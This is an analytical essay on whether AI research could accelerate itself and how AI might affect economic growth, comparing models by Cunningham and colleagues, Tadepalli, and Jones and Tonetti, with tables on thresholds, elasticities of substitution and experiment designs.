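where C is capability and T is training compute. While A is below T, one percent more A raises capability by one percent. Once A reaches T, better algorithms do nothing until the developer gets more compute. A company that held its compute fixed and measured p before that point would find a value of 1, with no warning that it was about to become zero.

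Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so abruptly. An innovation that works better at large scale also improves results at today's scale as soon as someone discovers it, and only the further gain requires more compute. The 9 percent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a company that already has many chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing so fast. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

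### A threshold of 15 percent

To apply their rule to today's AI, Cunningham and colleagues split the effect of capability on discovery into two steps. Capability raises research effort with an elasticity e, and research effort raises the pace of discovery with an elasticity λ, so q = λe. The condition pq > β then becomes

(λ/β) × e × p > 1.

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research. When technology grows at a constant rate, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They set p to 6.5 and measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that measure, e is approximately the proportional rise in research effort per index point. The condition is met if e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per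 point.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research effort 15 percent more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence on e, so they compare two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped engineers up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that using Claude had raised their productivity roughly fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

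The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times for themselves, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Gains in staff productivity also overstate gains in research effort, because research needs compute too. If staff account for a third of research spending and σ between staff and compute is 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per point.

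But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. If it rose steadily from zero and the overall gain were still fourfold, it would reach about 17 percent by the last point, which is above the threshold. With a twofold overall gain, it would reach 9 percent. We can't tell from the average whether the latest models meet the condition, which is what matters for the next step of the feedback.

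They also suggest estimating e from spending. If a one-point increase in ECI is equivalent to having γ percent more AI researchers of the old quality, then e is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older estimates put γ between 15 and 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, e would reach the threshold only if running AI researchers took up more than half of the research budget. No company has published that share.

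### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues list two newer estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress in pretraining at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The next table shows the threshold for each of these rates and for a sixfold gain, about halfway between 3.5-fold and tenfold in proportional terms, with the other inputs unchanged.

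| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% |

With a sixfold gain, the threshold is very close to the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's survey. If the gain were tenfold, the same survey would imply that AI research has been accelerating by itself since early 2025.

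The table may exaggerate this effect, because its inputs are not independent. If algorithms improved faster than we thought, each doubling of effective compute must have raised the ECI by less, so p may be lower too. If p is calculated by dividing the growth of the index by the growth of effective compute, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a sixfold gain in algorithms would lower the threshold only to about 12 percent.

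Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding reportedly grew 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 10 percent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, while other inputs still tripled each year, research effort would grow almost sevenfold a year. With a threefold gain in algorithms, the return to research would fall to 0.58 and the threshold would rise to 27 percent. But the formula for the return assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, which it may not do during such a surge.

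The conclusion that AI research is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way seems reasonable, mainly because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to support that conclusion on its own.

### Tadepalli's two returns

Tadepalli's calibration uses task automation instead of an index of capability. For a software intelligence explosion in that model, AI has to get more research out of each unit of compute (efficiency) and take over the remaining human tasks (capability), both fast enough. Each condition is a return that must exceed 1:

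r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β].

When technology improves by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The smaller of η and μ determines whether progress eventually accelerates. If efficiency rises too slowly, there are too few AI researchers for the tasks AI can do, and if the share of human-only tasks shrinks too slowly, people remain a bottleneck.

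Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth by the growth in research staff, which he puts at 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The table shows the r_E that each estimate would give on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
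| Pretraining compute for a given level of performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row, the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, has a weight of one sixth. Without it, the average r_E would be 1.26. Only the first row measures the cost of running models, which is what matters in Tadepalli's model, and that row covers a small set of open models over a year and a half.

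The capability return is 3.45, which looks much safer. The calculation starts from METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He then assumes the lengths of research tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction, about 60 percent, of the remaining human work.

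That fraction depends on another elasticity, k, the percentage fall in the remaining human work when the horizon rises by one percent. In a Pareto distribution, k is the same at every task length, but in Tadepalli's main data it rises from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four hours. He uses 1.31, which comes from only 15 tasks. The longest task in the data took people 18.5 hours, so the sample leaves out projects that last weeks or months and probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are. If so, 1.31 is too high. With a k of 0.52, the capability return would still be about 1.4, but if σ were also zero, it would drop to 0.5.

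To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did. The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

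Every draw in the simulation assumes that η and μ are constant "no matter the level of technology", so the draws capture uncertainty only about their values. Yet at the central estimate, a fall of about 6 percent in η, the efficiency return, is enough to prevent an explosion, and η could easily fall by that much as software approached the limits of the chips.

An explosion can also be slow. With a binding return of 1.07, a tenfold rise in cumulative research (after allowing for duplicated work) speeds up the growth of technology by only 17 percent. Technology would take about 17 years to reach infinity if it started from its historical growth rate, λ were 1 and the return of 1.07 applied from the beginning. With a return of 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval, it would take about one year. Both count as explosions in the simulation, but the assumption that compute and elasticities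 stay constant would almost certainly fail over 17 years.

### Older estimates of the return to software research

Earlier researchers estimated λ/β for software and asked what would happen if AI did all the research. If better software raises research effort R in proportion to A, the loop total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ/β does. So a return λ/β of 1 is the dividing line here too, but only after full automation.

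Tadepalli collects the published estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated a return of 0.83 for computer chess, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated a range of 1 to 4 by comparing how fast software and research inputs had doubled in several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli's own figure of 1.07 falls within all three ranges.

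The central estimates fall on both sides of 1, but most of the ranges are too wide to tell whether the true value is above or below it. Some of the disagreement may still be real, since chess programs and language models could have different returns.

Each figure is also an average over a period of history. Suppose research effort and software efficiency both doubled six times, giving an average return of 1. If the first three doublings of effort produced four doublings of efficiency and the last three produced only two, the return fell from 1.33 to 0.67. A forecaster using the average would expect steady growth after full automation, but progress would slow down. If the return had risen instead, the forecaster would fail to predict explosive growth.

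### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI helps their research. Cunningham and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared AI with human researchers at making research decisions. Its 2025 Claude models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can write a lot of code that adds little, but the comparison of decisions suggests that AI is improving at more than writing code.

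By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that AI progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of developing new AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026).

Google's assessment was more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work but people remain involved. We would expect this if AI were speeding up some steps of research while other steps limited the overall pace, as in the example of the two algorithms.

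In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without making the whole process significantly faster than before, especially if new algorithms are becoming harder to find. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

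None of these reports shows whether the loop total exceeds 1. A company that becomes four times as productive thanks to AI will make faster progress for a while, but the acceleration sustains itself only if each new model adds enough to research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Checking this would require measuring research productivity across several successive models. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by sorting its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rating how far AI has automated each. But as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic has published only the overall shares, which are not enough to work out how the remaining human tasks are distributed.

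## Explosive growth or slow acceleration: the same question for the whole economy

An economy has its own feedback loop, in which it invests part of its output in machines that help produce more output. The strength of this loop depends on s, capital's output elasticity. One percent more capital raises output by s percent, so output per unit of capital falls by (1 − s) percent. If s stays at one third and technology does not improve, a thousandfold increase in capital cuts output per unit of capital by 99 percent. Long before that point, the economy would need all its investment to replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop. Even a constant s of 0.9 would only postpone this. Capital can sustain growth by itself only if s approaches 1 as capital accumulates, whatever its value is today.

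### When capital can sustain growth

In a CES function, s approaches 1 if σ is above 1 and 0 if σ is below 1. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question about AI and growth is therefore whether capital will become a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

Albrecht's point about capital's share also applies to growth, because a σ above 1 is not quite enough for capital to sustain growth alone. Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year. Its capital stock grows only if each unit of capital produces more than 0.25 units of output a year. Today each unit produces 0.4, and capital's share, s, is one third. As capital accumulates and the workforce stays the same, output per unit of capital falls towards 0.13 if machines and people are perfect substitutes, and towards 0.04 if σ is 2. Without technological progress,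 growth stops in both cases. But if machines become 3 percent more productive every year, these lower limits rise above 0.25 after 21 and 58 years respectively, and from then on capital can sustain growth alone. If σ is 0.5, output has a ceiling however good the machines become, so growth depends on how fast workers become more productive.

Land and minerals could become the next bottleneck. If they are complements to machines, growth eventually ends and their owners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek consider this a distant prospect. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, with no marked upward trend, and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. So they assume a σ of 1 between resources and everything else, which keeps the resource share constant. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided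 by 1 − s. If full automation raises s from a third to 0.95, technical progress of one percent a year supports 20 percent growth instead of 1.5 percent. This result depends on the resource share staying at 5 percent while the economy expands enormously. If the share rose to 20 percent, growth would be only 5 percent.

Automating research alone has a smaller effect. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β, the return to research, is about one third for the whole economy. At that value, technology in the long run grows a third as fast as the population if people do the research, and half as fast as the population if machines do it. If the economy also reinvests output in machines, growth explodes when λ/(1 − s) exceeds β, so s must be above two thirds. Fully automated research would therefore not make growth explode with s at one third, but it would with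 s at 0.95.

### Measuring automation since 1950

The most detailed attempt to base such a forecast on data is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), co-written by Charles Jones, who introduced the ideas production function. The paper divides production into complementary tasks, as Benjamin Jones did for research, and assumes that firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply.

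The estimates of how many tasks firms had automated come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and rated how automated each one was at various dates. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

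Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. From this and official statistics, they infer that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the ones they already did. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth would not have happened.

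Jones and Tonetti lowered their value for σ between tasks from 0.5 in January 2026 to 0.3 in March. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports a value of 0.2. The argument for a low value is that estimates of σ between capital and labour, such as the 0.3 of Gechert and colleagues, also reflect automation, so they are an upper limit for σ between tasks.

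The choice of elasticity matters for simple calculations. In an article published in the summer of 2026, Jones considers a case where AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that GDP rises by 19 percent in this case. The formula for the ceiling on output gives this figure at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5, GDP would double.

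The next table shows how the March results for private business depend on the assumptions. The figures are lower bounds.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half as much automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth, percentage points | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

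The main conclusion holds for any of these values of σ, but not if the automation rate is far off. If ChatGPT overstated the rate by a factor of two, machines may have improved hardly any faster than people. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. Repetition would reduce random errors, but not a consistent tendency to exaggerate how much people did by hand in 1950.

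### Three futures with the same first 75 years

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. In their slow scenario, machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business. In their fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 percentage points a year.

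In the slow scenario of the March version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast scenario, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) shows growth reaching 13 percent in an updated fast scenario. Bayesian Investor dates that growth rate to 2040.

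Jones and Tonetti run each scenario with three assumptions about the last few tasks:

- Machines eventually do everything, and capital's share of income rises to 100 percent.
- People always do 3 percent of the tasks, and capital's share falls to zero.
- The share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share settles at about 36 percent.

In the slow scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, even to an economist with perfect records, although growth eventually explodes in the first and slows to about 0.5 percent a year in the second.

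The third case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is similar to the loop total for AI research:

Φ = (λ/β)[θ_L + θ_K s/(1 − s)].

Here, a 1% increase in ideas raises the productivity of machines at a given task by θ_K percent and that of people by θ_L percent, and s is the long-run capital share. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate.

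With σ at 0.3, Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario, so population growth of one percent a year eventually supports income growth of 19 percent a year. In a January talk, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and put Φ at 1.40, which implies explosive growth. Yet income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in that version, not far from the 13 percent in the later one, because they fit both versions to the same historical data.

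Small changes in the limiting elasticity can have the same effect. If the other March values stay fixed, Φ exceeds 1 once the long-run capital share is above 38 percent. The actual share was 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023, so past shares give little guidance about whether the long-run share will be above that threshold.

### Coey's criticism

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that little in the model is specific to AI. He objects that every idea in it raises machines' productivity at all tasks by the same percentage, whereas in practice the tasks that limit production would attract the most research, though he does not dispute the low σ. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it has only one stock of ideas. Coey would add digital workers as a third input, which firms could accumulate much faster than human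 labour. He also doubts that λ and β will stay the same once AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose experiments.

Coey was responding to the January version. The March version appeared 18 days after his criticism and added the fast scenario, in which machines improve much more quickly. It kept the single stock of ideas and the constant exponents.

The smooth path of automation is probably harder to defend than the constant σ between tasks, since the model already lets substitution between people and machines change as automation advances. Jones and Tonetti choose a formula for how hard each task is to automate and fit it to four dates. At the last date, 81 percent of tasks are automated. There are no data for the remaining 19 percent, where the formula is close to a power function and so in effect assumes a constant elasticity. Halving the number of human tasks takes a more than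 tenfold gain in machines' cost advantage, and halving it again takes another gain of the same size.

The formula might be roughly right if the remaining tasks are as varied as the earlier ones and each needs its own machine. But an AI system that could learn most jobs would make many tasks automatable at about the same time, so the number of human tasks would fall suddenly instead of smoothly. The decline could also slow down if the last few tasks were far harder than the formula implies.

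### Growth models that reach infinity

The extrapolations so far start from elasticities that hold growth back, but another group of models extrapolates an elasticity that speeds it up. Suppose that one percent more output always raises the growth rate by ε percent. If the economy grows at a rate g today, output becomes infinite after 1/(εg) years, a pattern economists call hyperbolic growth. With g at 3 percent and ε at 0.5, this takes 67 years. Even with ε at 0.01, output becomes infinite after about 3,300 years.

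Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to calculate when growth explodes. With Φ at 1.40, ε is 0.40, and an initial growth rate of 1.4 percent gives 178 years until the explosion. In the fast scenario, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2 percent, so the formula would give 22 years. Their simulation takes about 40 years because the remaining human tasks keep the feedback below its long-run strength for much of that time.

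The economist Michael Kremer proposed a hyperbolic model of human history in 1993. In his model, more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people, so the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a more flexible version, with random shocks, to 12,000 years of world output. His central estimate was that output would become infinite in about 2047.

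Robin Hanson had fitted much the same history in 2000 by combining three exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), in which output doubles roughly every 224,000, 900 and 6 years. When a faster mode starts small and gradually takes over, the growth rate of total output rises for a long time but never exceeds that of the fastest mode, so output never becomes infinite at a finite date.

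The two kinds of model can look similar. For example, one economy has two sectors, one growing at 1 percent a year and the other, initially a tenth of output, growing at 4 percent. The other economy is hyperbolic, with ε fixed at 0.5.

| Year | Growth, two sectors | ε, two sectors | Growth, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.48 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 1.7% | 0.55 | 1.7% |
| 70 | 2.4% | 0.38 | 2.4% |
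| 105 | 3.2% | 0.18 | 4.1% |
| 140 | 3.6% | 0.07 | 14% |
| 154 | 3.8% | 0.05 | Infinite |

The growth rates match to within a tenth of a percentage point for 70 years. The singularity comes entirely from the assumption that ε never falls. But Hanson also noted that each mode had grown about a hundred times faster than the one before, and suggested that a new mode might double output in days or weeks, so his model is not a reason to expect slow growth.

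The exponent has already fallen at least once. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman pointed out in his essay for Open Philanthropy. Richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. AI could restore the feedback, since a richer economy can build more chips and run more AI researchers. That is a good reason to think ε could be positive again, but it doesn't show that ε would return to its historical value or stay constant.

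Physical limits mean ε can't stay constant forever. Factories and robots take time to build copies of themselves, and as growth approaches the fastest possible rate of copying, ε must fall towards zero. Energy also limits the level of output. If energy use rose in proportion to output, a 5,000-fold expansion would require all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 3 percent growth this would take almost 300 years, but at 30 percent only 32. People could use energy more efficiently or collect it in space, so the limit on output may be much higher. Still, neither limit rules out several decades of extremely fast growth first.

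### From 0.1 to 30 percent

Published forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth differ by a factor of about 300. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel revised some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, the economy is growing at around 10 percent a year by 2040, and Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then.

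Some of these differences have nothing to do with functional form. Aghion and Bunel mainly dispute Acemoglu's figures, and Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios share the same production function and σ. To separate the two sources of disagreement, the next table shows the extra annual growth if machines become infinitely productive at part of the economy's work, with the gain spread evenly over 20 years and no extra investment or research.

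| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 33 percent | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 50 percent | 0.9% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 95 percent | 3.8% | 16% | 57% |

Changing σ from 0.2 to 0.5, the range that Jones and Tonetti used, multiplies the extra growth by about four in every row. Going from 2 to 95 percent of the economy multiplies it by about 150. Most of the gap between forecasts therefore seems to come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do and how soon. Functional form would matter more if σ could plausibly be as high as 0.75, but few economists who model tasks choose a value that high.

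The two sources also interact. Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ, but attributes the gap between their forecasts almost entirely to the date when robots match human workers. Both explanations can be true, because a low σ makes labour a bottleneck only while people still do some essential tasks.

Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. The evidence for the earlier date is mainly the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks AI can complete, plus some recent progress in robot dexterity. It is uncertain whether physical work will follow the same trend, and a ten-year delay would leave growth in 2040 far below 30 percent even if the rest of the forecast were right.

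## Forecasting without a fixed elasticity

A forecaster who distrusts a constant elasticity needs an alternative. Economists have written production functions in which σ can change, and researchers who study AI have proposed ways to collect evidence from conditions less like today's. All of these options still require an assumption about inputs nobody has yet observed, but some make that assumption easier to check.

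### Functions in which σ can change

N. S. Revankar published one of the simplest in 1971. As de Boer (1985), in *On the Relationship between Revankar's and Lu-Fletcher's Production Function*, restates it, σ depends linearly on the capital-labour ratio:

σ = 1 + c(K/L).

This function needs no more parameters than a CES function, but it breaks down when c is negative. If capital's output elasticity is one third and σ is 0.5 today, as in the three-curve example, σ falls to zero by the time capital has doubled. Output is then 15 percent higher, and any further capital would reduce it. If σ is 2 today, the function works at any level of capital, but a thousandfold increase in capital raises σ to 1,001. σ can also never cross 1, so complements always remain complements.

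Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, proposed a more general family. In one version,

σ = σ₀x^ψ,

where x is capital per worker as a multiple of a baseline, σ₀ is the value of σ at that baseline, and ψ is the percentage change in σ when x rises by one percent. So ψ is a superelasticity, and it is constant. A Cobb-Douglas function fixes the output elasticities, a CES function fixes σ, and this function fixes the rate at which σ changes. Growiec and Muck point out that one could take the same step again and let ψ vary at a constant rate. The constancy assumption moves up a level each time, and a distant forecast depends on it wherever it ends up.

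Functions with many inputs have the same problem. The function in *CRESH Production Functions* (Hanoch, 1971) lets σ vary and differ between pairs of inputs, but keeps the ratios between these elasticities fixed at every combination of inputs. If computing power replaces engineers twice as easily as it replaces scientists today, the function implies that this ratio will never change.

Growiec and Muck fitted six versions of their function to American data from 1948 to 2013. The versions differ in what σ depends on, such as capital per worker or the ratio of capital's income to labour's. All six fitted better than a constant σ. In most estimates, σ stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined, and it was higher when capital was more abundant relative to labour, after adjusting for technical progress.

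The next table shows forecasts of output after a thousandfold rise in capital, based on their estimates. The forecasts hold labour and technology fixed and start from a capital elasticity of one third. The single-equation method uses only the inputs and their income shares. The full system also uses output and estimates several equations together.

| What σ depends on | Estimation method | σ at the start | ψ | Output after a 1,000-fold rise |
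|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CES) | Single equation | 0.61 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Nothing (CES) | Full system | 0.76 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Capital per worker | Single equation | 0.59 | −3.9 | 1.1 |
| Capital per worker | Full system | 0.79 | 0.64 | 115 |
| Ratio of income shares | Full system | 0.87 | −8.0 | 9.7 |

In the fourth row, σ passes 1 once capital per worker has risen by 43 percent, and the ceiling on output disappears. In the third row, the estimate of ψ has the opposite sign and output hardly grows. Growiec and Muck think the single-equation estimate is probably biased by the business cycle, so the forecast of 1.1 deserves little weight. But the last two rows use the same method and fit the output data almost equally well, and their forecasts still differ by a factor of 12. Growiec and Muck conclude that no version is strongly or robustly better than the others.

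Economists can also estimate σ without assuming a formula for the whole curve. In *Robotic capital* (2024), Battisti, Del Gatto and colleagues estimated how easily industrial robots replace skilled and unskilled workers, using data from 35 countries and 17 industries between 1995 and 2009. For each observation, they fitted a quadratic curve to similar observations, giving the closest ones the most weight, and calculated σ from the curve's slope and curvature. This gave them a separate σ for each combination of country, industry and year.

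The estimated share of cases in which robots replaced unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones rose from half in the late 1990s to 60 percent in the early 2000s and 72 percent in the late 2000s. A model with a fixed σ for each type of worker would not have shown this rise.

The method needs a lot of data. Even with about 7,500 observations, only 37 percent of the estimates for skilled workers and 45 percent of those for unskilled workers were statistically significant. Robot prices were available for only seven countries, so Battisti and colleagues used prices from countries on the same continent for the rest. The method also doesn't work far from the data, where there are no similar observations to fit. The number of robots per American employee rose by about 90 percent over the period, so we can't use these estimates to predict what would happen if it rose a thousandfold.

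### Anchoring the far end

A forecaster can also ask experts how much faster AI research would go with unlimited researchers but only today's chips and software, and then choose a curve that matches both that ceiling and today's slope. Davidson reasoned about compute bottlenecks in roughly this way, inferring ρ from ceilings he found plausible.

Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending, so the output elasticity of research labour, s, is one third, and the experts' answer is 30 times. In a CES function, a limit M implies

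σ/(1 − σ) = −ln M / ln(1 − s).

The right-hand side is 3.40/0.405, or 8.4, so σ is 0.89. The table shows the resulting pace of research, and the pace for limits of 10 and 100. The last column uses a different curve, 30x^h/(x^h + 29), with the same slope today and the same limit of 30. Here x is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's, and h is 0.345.

| Researchers (multiple of today's) | CES, limit 10 | CES, limit 30 | CES, limit 100 | Other curve, limit 30 |
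|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 | 14 | 21 | 24 |

For a thousandfold increase, the forecast isn't very sensitive to the experts' answer. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 increases the forecast only from 4.6 to 6.5, because research is still well short of the higher limits. In the three-curve example, which has the same initial slope but no anchor, the forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 126.

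But the anchor does not determine the path between today and the limit. If the elasticity stayed at one third until research reached the limit, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make research 10 times as fast. If the elasticity immediately dropped to 0.1 and stayed there, the same increase would make research only twice as fast. Both paths match today's slope and eventually reach the limit of 30 times today's speed.

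The bigger problem is that nobody has observed the limit. Experts may also interpret the question differently. Some might imagine an unlimited staff working for a week with today's methods, while others might give the staff a year to invent cheaper experiments. And if σ is actually 1 or more, there is no limit, so asking for a number would itself introduce an error. Theory can sometimes supply an upper bound instead. By Amdahl's law, for example, a project that spends two thirds of its time waiting for training runs can't become more than 1.5 times as fast unless those runs can be skipped or shortened.

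### Experiments on research inputs

Better evidence would come from deliberately varying the inputs. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. They also want to test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. Since this would be expensive, they offer two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

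The survey's three answers are enough to work out σ. The table shows what a manager with perfect judgement would report, assuming that s is again one third and that doubling both inputs doubles progress.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Twice the compute | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Twice as much of both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If σ is 1, the first two answers multiply to give the third. Researchers and compute are complements if the product is smaller than the third answer, and substitutes if it is larger. But the manager has to distinguish a gain of 20 percent from one of 30 percent without having seen either. If teams duplicate much of each other's work, so that doubling both inputs raises progress by only 41 percent (λ = 0.5), the gain from doubling researchers would be between 10 and 14 percent. I doubt that managers can judge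 this so precisely, though their answers might show whether they see compute or staff as the tighter constraint.

A randomised experiment would have the same difficulty if it only doubled an input. Suppose equally equipped teams typically differ twofold in what they achieve. To tell σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 by doubling the researchers on some teams, a company would need about 3,000 teams in each group (for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level). If it could raise some teams' research labour a hundredfold, it would need only six teams in each group, because those teams would progress 1.5 times as fast if σ = 0.5 and 4.6 times as fast if σ = 1. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents, so an experiment with AI labour can cover the range that forecasts are about.

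The results would apply to the AI model used in the experiment. Extra copies of a weak model may soon run out of improvements they can find, as in METR's NanoGPT experiment, while a better model might keep finding them. Teams inside a company also learn from one another, so a team with little compute may look more productive than a whole company with little compute would be. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether small-scale results carry over to the largest models requires paying for a training run at that scale, which few organisations can do.

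*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports experiments on how AI agents use a research budget, in which a fixed model produced more results and solved harder problems when it had more compute to run on. These experiments establish the direction of the effect, but they don't measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

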